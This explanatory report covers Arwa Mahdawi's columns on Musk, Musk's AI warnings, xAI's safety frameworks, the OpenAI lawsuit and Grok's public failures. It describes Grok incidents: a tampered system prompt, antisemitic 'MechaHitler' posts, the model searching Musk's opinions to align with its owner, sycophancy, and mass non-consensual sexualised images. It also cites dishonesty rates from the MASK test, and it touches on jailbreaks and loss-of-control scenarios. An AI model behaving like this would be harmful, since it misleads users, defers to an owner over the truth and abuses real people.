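# Arwa Mahdawi on Elon Musk, xAI, Grok and Musk's AI warnings

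## Who is Arwa Mahdawi, and what has she written about Musk and AI?

Arwa Mahdawi is a Palestinian-British columnist for the Guardian who writes about politics and popular culture and has repeatedly criticized Elon Musk. Musk runs SpaceX and Tesla, and he controls the social network X and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. He has warned for years that artificial intelligence could be dangerous, so his own role in the AI industry is an obvious subject for a critic.

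Arwa Mahdawi's author page at Hachette UK describes her as a London-born, New York-based writer, speaker and business consultant with a weekly Guardian column. Her contributor biography at The World, an American public radio programme, calls her a brand strategist and lists technology among her subjects, along with marketing, race and women's issues. Neither biography mentions training in computer science, and she writes about AI as a generalist with experience in branding.

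She also created Rent-A-Minority, a spoof website for an "Uber for diversity", where companies could supposedly hire a member of a minority. The joke depends on readers seeing that the service is fake and having met companies that would gladly use it. Hachette UK says on its page, "before you ask", that the site is satire.

Opinion columnists work somewhere between satirists, who can make things up as long as the audience knows they are doing so, and reporters, who can't make things up and owe the reader a source for each claim. A columnist's facts have to be right, but columnists choose the facts that suit their argument and are free to joke and pass judgement.

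NPR's November 2023 interview *Writer says Palestinian lives are undervalued* gives a fair idea of how Mahdawi does this. The host, Scott Detrow, asked her about a column on the war in Gaza whose opening he called "pretty direct and blunt". He played a clip in which President Biden said he had no confidence in the death toll that Palestinians were giving. Mahdawi took Biden to mean that Palestinians were not "worthy of being believed". Anyone can check what Biden said, but her reading is an inference about his attitude, and a listener could reject it without doubting the clip. Biden might have distrusted only the officials doing the counting.

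The same separation applies to anything she writes about Musk. A column is good evidence of what its writer thought at the time, and it can point readers to facts worth looking up. It is weak evidence of what Musk privately intended when he started an AI company, or of how often a chatbot goes wrong across millions of conversations. Answering those questions requires court records, company documents and measurements.

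### Musk, OpenAI, xAI, Grok and X

Musk co-founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. He has since taken the company to court. Drew called the trial the AI boom's "greatest grudge match" in *Doom Ban, Meme Coins and 7 More Highlights from Musk v. OpenAI*.

Musk began buying shares in Twitter in January 2022, offered to take the company private in April and paid $44bn for it in October. Slobodian and Tarnoff (2026), in *Elon Musk vs the woke mind virus*, note that the price was more than eight times Twitter's 2021 revenue and think the deal made little financial sense. Musk renamed the network X in 2023.

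Musk launched xAI in July 2023. Pastis (2023) covered the launch for Fortune in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, a headline that contrasted the new company with his earlier warning. That November, xAI released a test version of its chatbot, Grok, to paying users of X. Grok runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Musk meant it to rival ChatGPT, and xAI advertised its sense of humour and its direct access to posts on X. Rumage writes in *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* that the company's original goal was to make generative AI less "woke".

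Grok replies to users on X in public, so its failures have had a large audience. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) described its Holocaust denial in May 2025, and Prospect's *Misogynist world of Grok* described sexualised images made by altering pictures of real people to undress them without their consent.

On 28 March 2025 Musk announced that xAI had bought X, paying entirely in shares, and he valued the combined company at $113bn (Silverman, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI Grift*). xAI has since become a subsidiary of SpaceX, according to *One man one trillion dollars* by Oligarch Watch, a newsletter on the very rich. The newsletter also reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920m a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for computing power from xAI's data centres. That comes to about $30bn over 33 months. SpaceX is therefore partly an AI business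 now, which matters for reading what Mahdawi wrote about Musk's fortune in 2026.

### The columns in order of date

Mahdawi's columns were unavailable, so this account of them relies on listings and other publications' reports. The evidence varies a lot from column to column and is thin in places.

For the oldest column, *Is Elon Musk Going To Turn into the Same Sort of Joke* (2022), there is only a catalogue entry on Watching America, a site that collects and translates foreign commentary on the United States. The entry gives the author and date but none of the text. The fullest record is *Arwa Mahdawi*, a directory profile for publicists and media monitors, which has short unsigned summaries of 26 Guardian pieces from June to August 2026. Sixteen date from June, so she was publishing more often than weekly that month. Six of the 26 deal with Musk or AI, all of them from June. The other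 twenty range from Pete Hegseth's campaign against beards in the US military to creatine at breakfast.

The Week's *Elon Musk*, a digest of press opinion, quotes one of the June columns. Ra2ej's *Beware What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2026), an article on a website that publishes in Arabic and English, repeats the argument of a Guardian opinion piece about chatbots and privacy.

| Date | Column | Evidence for its content |
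|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2022 | Whether Musk would become the same sort of joke as Trump | Title only |
| By 14 May 2026 | Chatbots are not confidential (author undocumented) | Report by Ra2ej |
| June 2026 | "How will AI sycophancy change us?" | Unsigned summary |
| June 2026 | "Thank God for Pope Leo" | Unsigned summary |
| June 2026 | "Think Musk the billionaire was bad?" | Unsigned summary; quotation in The Week |
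| June 2026 | "Momfluencers are co-parenting with AI" | Unsigned summary |
| June 2026 | "The curious case of Elias Thorne" | Unsigned summary |
| June 2026 | "Doubt that Elon Musk ‘earned’ his trillion?" | Unsigned summary |

The directory lists entries from newest to oldest and gives the month of each but not the day. The order of the June columns in the table assumes that the directory also lists entries within a month from newest to oldest.

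The 2022 column came out two months after Musk bought Twitter and about seven months before he launched xAI, so it can't have been about xAI or Grok. In the headline, Donald Trump is already a joke, and the question is whether Musk will become one too. That comparison reads rather differently now that Trump has won the presidency again, in 2024. But newspaper headlines are often written by editors, and this one is only a question, so we can't tell from it what Mahdawi argued or predicted.

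According to Ra2ej, the Guardian piece on chatbots warned that AI tools are not therapists, diaries or legally protected confession boxes, and pointed to legal disputes involving OpenAI figures. What people type to a chatbot may later be used as evidence or seen by someone they never meant to tell. The warning is sound as far as it goes, because the law in many countries gives some protection to what a patient tells a therapist, and that protection does not automatically extend to the same words typed into a company's chatbot. Ra2ej mentions only "a Guardian opinion piece", and the directory's summaries start in June, so nothing documents that Mahdawi wrote it. Although the subject would suit her, the argument should not count as hers.

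Her four June columns on AI are mostly about what the technology does to the people who use it. The first is about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users and agree with them. According to the summary in the *Arwa Mahdawi* profile, she argues that flattering machines distort the thinking of the public and of powerful people alike, can worsen delusions and make it harder for people to correct their own mistakes. In the column on Pope Leo XIV, she praises him for challenging both authoritarian politics and unregulated AI, and draws on an encyclical in which he warned that a weaker respect for truth endangers democracy. The column on "momfluencers", mothers with large social media followings, is about women who hand part of the planning of family life to ChatGPT. She considers this alongside the unequal share of that work that women still do in heterosexual households.

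Elias Thorne is a character who keeps appearing in stories written by language models. Researchers found that the major models repeatedly use the same small stock of names, places and professions, and Thorne has since spread to self-published books and online videos. The summary offers two likely causes: constraints that push models towards safe, uncopyrighted material, and models learning from each other's output. It also links the repetition to model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when developers train AI systems on text from other AI systems. That link is loose, because a recurring name shows that the models write similar fiction, while showing collapse would require comparing successive generations of models and finding that the later ones are worse.

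Mahdawi's two columns on Musk himself are about money and power. She apparently wrote the first before he became the world's first trillionaire, since its summary refers to his "expected rise" to that status. She treats the prospect as a threat to democracy, citing his financial support for Trump, his direct part in government decisions and the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. She also cites Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that opened elections to unlimited outside spending. In the second column, she looks back on his time as a trillionaire, described as "brief" in the summary, and disputes conservative commentators' claim that he earned the money. She attributes his wealth to systemic inequality, early privilege, political influence bought through election spending, and regulatory manoeuvring.

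The Week confirms that the first of these is Mahdawi's, but the words it clearly attributes to her, about Musk the billionaire being bad and readers needing to brace themselves, are nearly identical to the headline. The digest then gives Musk's wealth after SpaceX's stock market flotation as $1.1 trillion and quotes someone calling it "obscene" that the country minted a trillionaire while many Americans struggle to pay for food and housing. It isn't clear whether the speaker is Mahdawi. The harshest lines in the digest, including the one about a "Bond movie villain", are by Will Bunch of The Philadelphia Inquirer.

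None of the six June summaries connects Musk with AI. Those of the Musk columns cover his fortune and his politics but don't mention xAI, Grok or his suit against OpenAI. Those of the AI columns cover chatbots and tech leaders in general but don't mention Musk. SpaceX owns xAI, which ties his fortune to the AI business, but the summaries don't show Mahdawi making that connection. They also don't discuss existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. The closest is a remark in the sycophancy column about tech leaders' quasi-religious faith in AI and their ambitions for "transhuman or posthuman futures". Her position on Musk's AI warnings, xAI and Grok is therefore undocumented here, and it would be a mistake to infer it from her opinion of his money.

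### The Guardian's partnership with OpenAI

Mahdawi's newspaper, the Guardian, has a commercial interest in OpenAI, one of the companies involved. On 14 February 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a licensing partnership with Guardian Media Group, the paper's owner, that would put Guardian journalism in front of ChatGPT's users, then 300 million a week, partly as extended summaries. Keith Underwood, the group's chief financial and operating officer, said the deal recognised the intellectual property rights and value in the paper's journalism. Press Gazette, which covers the news trade, noted that the Guardian and other publishers had sued another AI company, Cohere, the day before, accusing it of using their content without permission.

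The arrangement has embarrassed the Guardian at least once. In early 2026 it ran a comment piece by the historian Rutger Bregman urging readers to cancel ChatGPT. The New World's *The Guardian’s hypocrisy over OpenAI* (2026) criticised the paper for this and quoted Carole Cadwalladr, formerly of the Observer, then the Guardian's sister paper, who said the "rank hypocrisy stinks".

The Bregman episode is mildly reassuring about Mahdawi's commentary, though, because the Guardian probably wouldn't have printed a call to boycott OpenAI's main product if OpenAI could veto criticism. Subtler pressure is harder to rule out, and a defender of Musk might still object that the Guardian does business with the company he took to court. That could be a reason to read the paper's coverage of the case more carefully, but it doesn't explain Mahdawi's interest in Musk. She was already comparing him with Trump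 in December 2022, more than two years before the Guardian and OpenAI announced their deal.

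## Do Musk's warnings about AI fit with founding xAI and suing OpenAI?

Critics have long complained that Musk warns about AI while helping to build it. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023), an article on that year's AI summit in Britain, says he "has long played it both ways on AI". Mahdawi's own view is undocumented, so this complaint and the arguments below about xAI's safety record and the OpenAI suit come from reporters, rival researchers, lawyers and other commentators.

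Musk was warning about AI long before he had an AI company of his own. Pastis cites a 2014 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which Musk compared AI developers to the man in the stories who is sure his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. In the summer of 2017, Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and asked for regulation. On 12 August he tweeted that it carried "vastly more risk than North Korea". On 4 September he tweeted that competition between countries for the best AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.

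He was also putting money into AI, as an early investor in DeepMind, the British lab that Google bought, and as the main funder of OpenAI, which he co-founded as a nonprofit in 2015. He left OpenAI's board in 2018. In a CNBC interview in May 2023, when ChatGPT was a huge success, he called himself "a huge idiot" for leaving OpenAI before it took off and said he disagreed with companies profiting from AI. That year he also backed a call for a pause in AI development, and in July he launched xAI.

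On 2 November 2023 Musk told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that AI would mostly be a "force for good" but could be "the most destructive force in history". The test version of Grok came out that weekend. On 28 April 2026, while testifying in his suit against OpenAI, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all", according to Roytburg (2026). He also said that the day when AI could surpass human intelligence "is approaching fast" (Washington Examiner, *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*).

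### The charge of inconsistency

Written out as an argument, the charge goes like this:

1. Musk says that AI could destroy civilisation.
2. Nobody who sincerely believed that about a technology would help to build it.
3. Musk co-founded OpenAI, and then founded xAI, to build it.
4. So Musk doesn't sincerely believe his own warnings.

The second premise is the weak one, because someone who expects others to build a dangerous technology anyway may prefer to build it first and more carefully. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and founded OpenAI with Musk that year. Public Notice's *Musk aims to kneecap OpenAI with Altman trollsuit*, a commentary hostile to both men, quotes the line. Altman may have been insincere too, but the critic would need evidence of that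 beyond the fact that he builds AI.

A more modest premise is that someone who sincerely believes AI is dangerous would build it only if he took at least as much care as his competitors. This premise is harder to dismiss, and it makes xAI's safety record the main evidence.

It's hard to see what Musk would have gained from insincere warnings about AI in 2014, nine years before xAI. He also said similar things in private, writing in a 2016 email to Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be "really bad news". But the email also shows him thinking about AI as a contest, so he may have been both frightened of the technology and jealous of the people ahead in it.

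The theory that Musk warns about AI to slow down rivals fits the evidence better from 2023 onwards. A pause would have suited a company with no model on the market, and he sued OpenAI eight months after xAI's launch. But the theory doesn't explain his earlier warnings, and the regulation he asked for in 2017 would now bind xAI as well. xAI has, however, asked the courts to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what goes into training their models. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the company lost its first request for an injunction. Someone could consistently want rules against catastrophe and oppose this one, since training data is a trade secret, but the lawsuit suggests that xAI welcomes regulation selectively.

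The best explanation for this sequence is that Musk believes AI is dangerous and thinks he should be the one to build it. He and Altman conceived OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. By 2017 he was pushing to become its chief executive and tie it to Tesla, and he left when he didn't get his way. After OpenAI succeeded without him, he founded xAI, a company he controlled. Some of this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in making him look power-hungry.

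That would make Musk sincere, but not necessarily right. Every founder who decides that he alone can be trusted with AI adds another competitor to the race, and Musk warned in 2017 that racing could start a war. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, reports that Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in the OpenAI case, made a similar point to Musk's lawyers. She said that Musk, "despite these risks, is creating a company that is in the exact same space," and that there were people who didn't want to put humanity's future in his hands.

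None of this settles whether AI is dangerous. Even if Musk profits from fear of AI, the size of the risk depends on what AI systems can do and whether their developers can control them. Motives matter more when we have only the speaker's word. If Musk claimed to have seen something alarming inside xAI but showed nobody the evidence, it would be reasonable to ask what he stood to gain.

The trial didn't settle whether Musk's warnings are right either. His side called Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, as an expert on safety, but the judge barred him from giving an opinion on how likely a catastrophe or human extinction was, according to The Mendocino Voice. When the argument turned to extinction anyway, she told Musk's lawyer to return to the issue at trial, TechRadar reports.

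### xAI's safety record

If Musk's justification for building AI is that careful people should do it, xAI needs to be careful. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined other AI companies in promising to disclose what their models can do, which uses are inappropriate and how they assess the risks. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework covering malicious use and loss of control, which means people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover the version of Grok that people were already using. xAI planned to update the draft within three months but took six.

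In the meantime, xAI released Grok 4. At the launch in July 2025, Musk called the model smarter than almost all graduate students and, minutes later, "better than Ph.D. level", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). But xAI published no system card, a developer's report on a new model's test results, limitations and dangers. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted this with Musk's long campaign for higher safety standards. She also pointed out that Google and OpenAI had released models before their reports were ready. Those companies published their reports late, but xAI had not published one at that point.

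Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Anthropic competes with xAI, but the question was fair. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. His answer rebutted the accusation that xAI did no testing, though outsiders still had to take the company's word for what the tests found.

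xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, about six weeks after the launch. The same day xAI (2025) put out its finished framework, and this time it covered models such as Grok without limiting itself to future ones. The reception was poor. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected above all to how the company measured the risk of losing control. It relied on MASK, a test of whether a model lies when it has a reason to, and treated a dishonesty rate below one in two as acceptable for release. AI Lab Watch called this "crazy". A low score for lying wouldn't show that people could control a model, and a model that lies almost half the time hardly has a low score.

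Within about a week xAI had gone over even that limit. A postscript to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that xAI's programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI's defence was that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas open to misuse, and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The first point has some force, because a weaker model can do less damage. The second is odd, because programming agents write and run code on real computers, one of the places where losing control of an AI would matter most. The limit doesn't restrain xAI much if the company can explain it away in the first week.

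The company's safety documentation has improved since then. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI says it remains committed to safety, evaluates models from training to deployment and publishes a detailed report on each frontier model. Its published documents support at least some of this. The December 2025 framework from xAI (2025) covers catastrophic risk as California law defines it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports tests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, issued under the company's newer name, runs to about 40 pages and includes sections on child safety, self-harm and flattery of users.

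xAI's framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, requires the company to evaluate a model's risks before releasing it to the public (xAI, 2026). xAI itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It calls exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". That is true of the details, and xAI also says it measures warning signs such as deception. But its example of speculation is a superintelligent AI that escapes its developers and wreaks havoc, which is close to the story Musk had told a jury two months earlier. If Musk thinks this is a serious possibility, his company's main safety document doesn't convey that.

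xAI's rivals have weak frameworks too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks with "weak teeth", sometimes without numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. So the criticism isn't peculiar to xAI. Still, Musk needs his company to be more careful than the others for his justification to work, and sharing their faults doesn't help him there.

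SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026 and listed on the stock market on 12 June. Four days later, SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission to complain that SpaceX's filings hadn't mentioned the exodus of xAI co-founders after the takeover. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) covers the letter. Losing founders might weaken a company's safety work, but the letter is about what investors were entitled to know, so it is poor evidence that this happened at xAI.

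### The suit against OpenAI

Musk accuses Altman and Brockman of turning OpenAI, a charity he helped fund that was supposed to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit, into a business. He first sued in March 2024 and refiled in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). Most reports put his donations at $38m, though Public Notice says about $44m. SiliconANGLE describes a single gift at the 2015 launch, while OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) says he gave the money over OpenAI's first years. OPB's version fits better with a September 2017 email in which Musk threatened to stop funding the project.

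Musk began with 26 claims, including breach of contract, antitrust violations and racketeering. By April 2026, four remained against OpenAI: fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit it would be unfair to keep) and breach of charitable trust (using money given for a charitable purpose for something else). Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, faced a claim of aiding the breach of trust. Just before the trial, Musk offered to drop both fraud claims, and the judge agreed.

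The remedies Musk sought changed even more. In a court filing of 10 April, OpenAI (2026) said that in January he had asked for a single remedy, a payment of more than $100bn from the OpenAI nonprofit to himself. The filing is one side's account, but it cites dated documents. Musk's expert multiplied the value of OpenAI's business by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that the expert credited to Musk's contributions. Public Notice gives the total as $134bn, roughly 3,500 times what Musk had donated.

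On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his demands. He now wanted any wrongful gains returned to the charity, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring undone. His lawyer told The Wall Street Journal that he was "not seeking a single dollar for himself". OpenAI accused him of ambushing it, and argued that he had no standing to recover money on the nonprofit's behalf because the judge had already dismissed such claims. It also noted that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had approved the restructuring, and that Musk's own expert on nonprofits had said he was concerned with earlier restructurings.

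The January demand fits poorly with the view that the suit was purely a defence of charity, because the charity would have paid the money and Musk would have kept it. The April version fits his stated purpose much better, but it would also have done more damage to xAI's main competitor by removing its leaders and corporate structure.

OpenAI made that rivalry central to its defence. Its lawyers argued that Musk wanted to undercut the company's growth and strengthen xAI, and the company blamed the suit on jealousy and "a desire to derail a competing AI company" in a statement. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that Musk denied this. But in an earlier version of his complaint, he had accused OpenAI of making investors promise not to fund competitors such as xAI, so his company's business interests were part of the case. xAI also sued OpenAI separately, accusing it of stealing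 trade secrets. A judge dismissed that suit in June 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced one of its former engineers to steal them, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Musk could be acting out of self-interest and still have a good case, and there was evidence for it. When he demanded in 2017 that OpenAI commit to staying a nonprofit, Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Around the same time, Brockman wrote in his diary that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers said in January 2026 that a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised not to convert OpenAI.

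OpenAI countered that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever and that Musk's donations came without conditions. Its lawyer, William Savitt, questioned Musk about emails from before the founding that discussed whether an ordinary for-profit company would be better, PBS reports. Musk also accepted on the stand that the project would need some for-profit component because training AI models costs so much.

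The jury never weighed any of this. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI had launched its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Musk did not sue until 2024. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Fortune (2026).

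The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. He wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" The jury had just decided that question. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing is a question of fact, and appeal courts are reluctant to disturb a jury's findings of fact. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that the evidence on the charity claim was strong and that no one had ruled on it. There is no known decision on the appeal.

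Well before the trial, the journalist Mathew Ingram argued in *Elon Musk makes a good point* that Musk's motives weren't the main issue. He allowed that "naked self-interest" may drive the suit, but still asked what became of OpenAI's promise to share its research so that outsiders could learn from it and watch for dangers. OpenAI says it needed billions of dollars a year for computing power, far more than it thought a nonprofit could raise. That explains why it sought investors, but it doesn't explain as well why it became less open. A company can take investment and still publish its research, although investors may well prefer that it didn't.

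Ingram's question is a good one, but Musk is badly placed to ask it. In 2023 he objected to companies profiting from AI, yet xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which he agreed on the stand is a for-profit company. Savitt asked him why he hadn't set up a nonprofit of his own since 2018. Musk replied that he thought OpenAI was the one he had started, "but they stole it". That accounts for the money he gave OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why he didn't make xAI a charity when he founded it in 2023.

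## What do Grok's outputs show about Musk's control and political influence?

Grok's racist or sexually abusive posts may sometimes reflect what Musk wants, as people often assume because he controls xAI. But a company has several ways to influence what its chatbot produces, and all of them can have results that nobody intended.

### How a company steers a chatbot

A language model picks up opinions and mistakes from its training text, and its developers can change the mix but can't check every page. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek (2025) that Grok learned partly from posts on X, where misinformation and conspiracy theories are common. Musk complains that too much training data is left-wing. "The right doesn't write very much!" he posted in July 2025, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's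 xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

In the next stage, post-training, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rate highly. Slobodian and Tarnoff describe internal xAI documents, obtained by the journalist Grace Kay, with instructions for these raters. Under the instructions, Grok shouldn't bring up "systemic and institutional" racism without evidence or other perspectives, and if a user asked whether people can be racist towards white people, the answer was a "hard yes". One worker told Kay that they seemed to be training "the Maga version of ChatGPT". Post-training can fail because the raters' instructions are slanted, or because the model applies what it learned to situations the ratings didn't cover.

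The system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before any user writes to it, is much quicker to change because it needs no retraining. That makes it tempting to edit in a hurry, and Mahadevan warned that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" a chatbot's behaviour. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* contrasts this with an Anthropic experiment that made its chatbot Claude obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had to find and amplify the parts of the model that represented the bridge, which took far more work than adding a sentence.

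Grok can also search the web and X before it answers. This gives it current information, but it may repeat false claims or copy an ugly tone from the pages and posts it finds.

A company can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and restrict who can use a feature. A request can still get through if the user finds wording that gets around the safeguards (a "jailbreak"), if the company didn't foresee the request, or if it never built the safeguard.

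### The "white genocide" replies, May 2025

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered many people who tagged it on X with a lecture about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. One had wanted to check a baseball player's salary. Another, according to DiResta in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, had posted a video of a kitten playing with water in a sink.

There is no evidence of a genocide of white South Africans, but Musk had been promoting the idea, and the Trump administration had just given refugee status to a group of them. But in its reply about baseball, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and mentioned that South African courts had rejected it. This is roughly what one would expect if somebody had ordered the chatbot to raise the subject but hadn't managed to change what it had learned about it.

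xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. It said the change had bypassed its review process and violated its values, but it didn't name the person responsible. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees changing them without review, and to hire a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock. Grok also offered the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci an explanation, including the supposed text of the new instruction, but Platformer rightly discounts this, since chatbots make things up about themselves too.

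In a similar incident in February, users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said Musk wasn't involved and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the instruction. So twice in three months, somebody at xAI had changed the prompt in a way that suited Musk's politics or reputation. That doesn't show that he asked for either change, because employees can guess what their boss would like.

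### Antisemitic posts and searches for Musk's opinions, July 2025

The July episode goes back to June, when an X user pointed Musk to a Grok answer stating that right-wing violence had killed more Americans than left-wing violence. Slobodian and Tarnoff write that the answer was correct, but Musk promised action. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that weekend the company told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

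On 8 July a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg mocked children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok responded with remarks about Jewish surnames and "anti-white" activism. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, it recommended Hitler and later described rounding people up and putting them in camps as "effective". It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain. xAI temporarily took the chatbot offline.

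Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. Mahdawi criticised this weakness in chatbots generally in her column on sycophancy, but there is no record of her view of the three Grok episodes.

xAI gave a fuller explanation late on 11 July, when it apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". It blamed a recent update containing "deprecated code", which had made Grok susceptible to what users were posting on X, extremist views included, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The code was an outdated instruction in the system prompt that made Grok mirror the tone and context of posts, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes it. xAI called the incident isolated and said the underlying model wasn't at fault. It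 removed the code and said it had reworked the whole system.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Grok was replying to a nasty thread, and it brought up Hitler in response to a leading question. But the explanation focuses on the mirroring instruction, and xAI had also just told Grok to be politically incorrect. Both instructions could have contributed, and outsiders can't tell how much each did. They could at least see the newer one, because xAI had kept its promise from May to publish the prompts.

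Grok 4 came out on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it looked up Musk's views before answering political questions, including some about Israel and the Palestinians. Nolan reported xAI's explanation in the article that covered the model's missing safety report. When someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it had information that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company". When asked its surname, it also searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. xAI changed the prompts to stop both behaviours and published the details.

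If that account is right, nobody ordered Grok to consult Musk. That is only partly reassuring, because it means the owner's opinions can shape a chatbot's answers even when no one at the company intends it. Nobody could have predicted this from a published system prompt.

### The sexualised images, December 2025 to January 2026

Grok's account on X could edit pictures as well as answer questions. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress real women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly.

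*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times report, estimates that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women between 31 December and 8 January. Figures from Tweet Binder, an analytics company, showed that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in that period, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters ran 525,000 of the 4.4 million through two AI models, one to find pictures containing women and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women, and applied that share to the 4.4 million to get 1.8 million.

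The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It judged 65% of them to be sexualised and estimated a total of just over three million sexualised images. The total is higher partly because it includes men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which the group scaled up to more than 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone could move that figure by about a fifth either way. The group isn't a neutral party, because Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech. But Computer Weekly reports a similar result from another organisation, AI Forensics, which studied 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok, mostly from the last week of December. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire".

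None of these studies measured consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted swimwear as revealing clothing, and some of the people pictured may have asked for the edit themselves, as Musk presumably did. The number of non-consensual sexualised images is therefore lower than the reported totals. But if a tenth of the Times's 1.8 million images showed women who hadn't agreed, that would be 180,000 in nine days.

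xAI didn't answer the Times's questions, and the company's reported statements gave no technical cause of the kind it had offered in 2025. Musk put the responsibility on users, saying on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users. The following week it said it would stop anyone using Grok's X account to put real people in bikinis or other revealing clothing. Grok mostly complied, though it still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website.

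### What regulators did

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risks, kept illegal images away from people in Britain and removed them quickly. Ofcom (2026) called X's new restrictions "a welcome development" but continued the investigation. It can fine a company £18m or 10% of its worldwide revenue, and in serious cases ask a court to block the site, according to National Technology News' *UK watchdog investigates X over Grok sexualised image abuse*.

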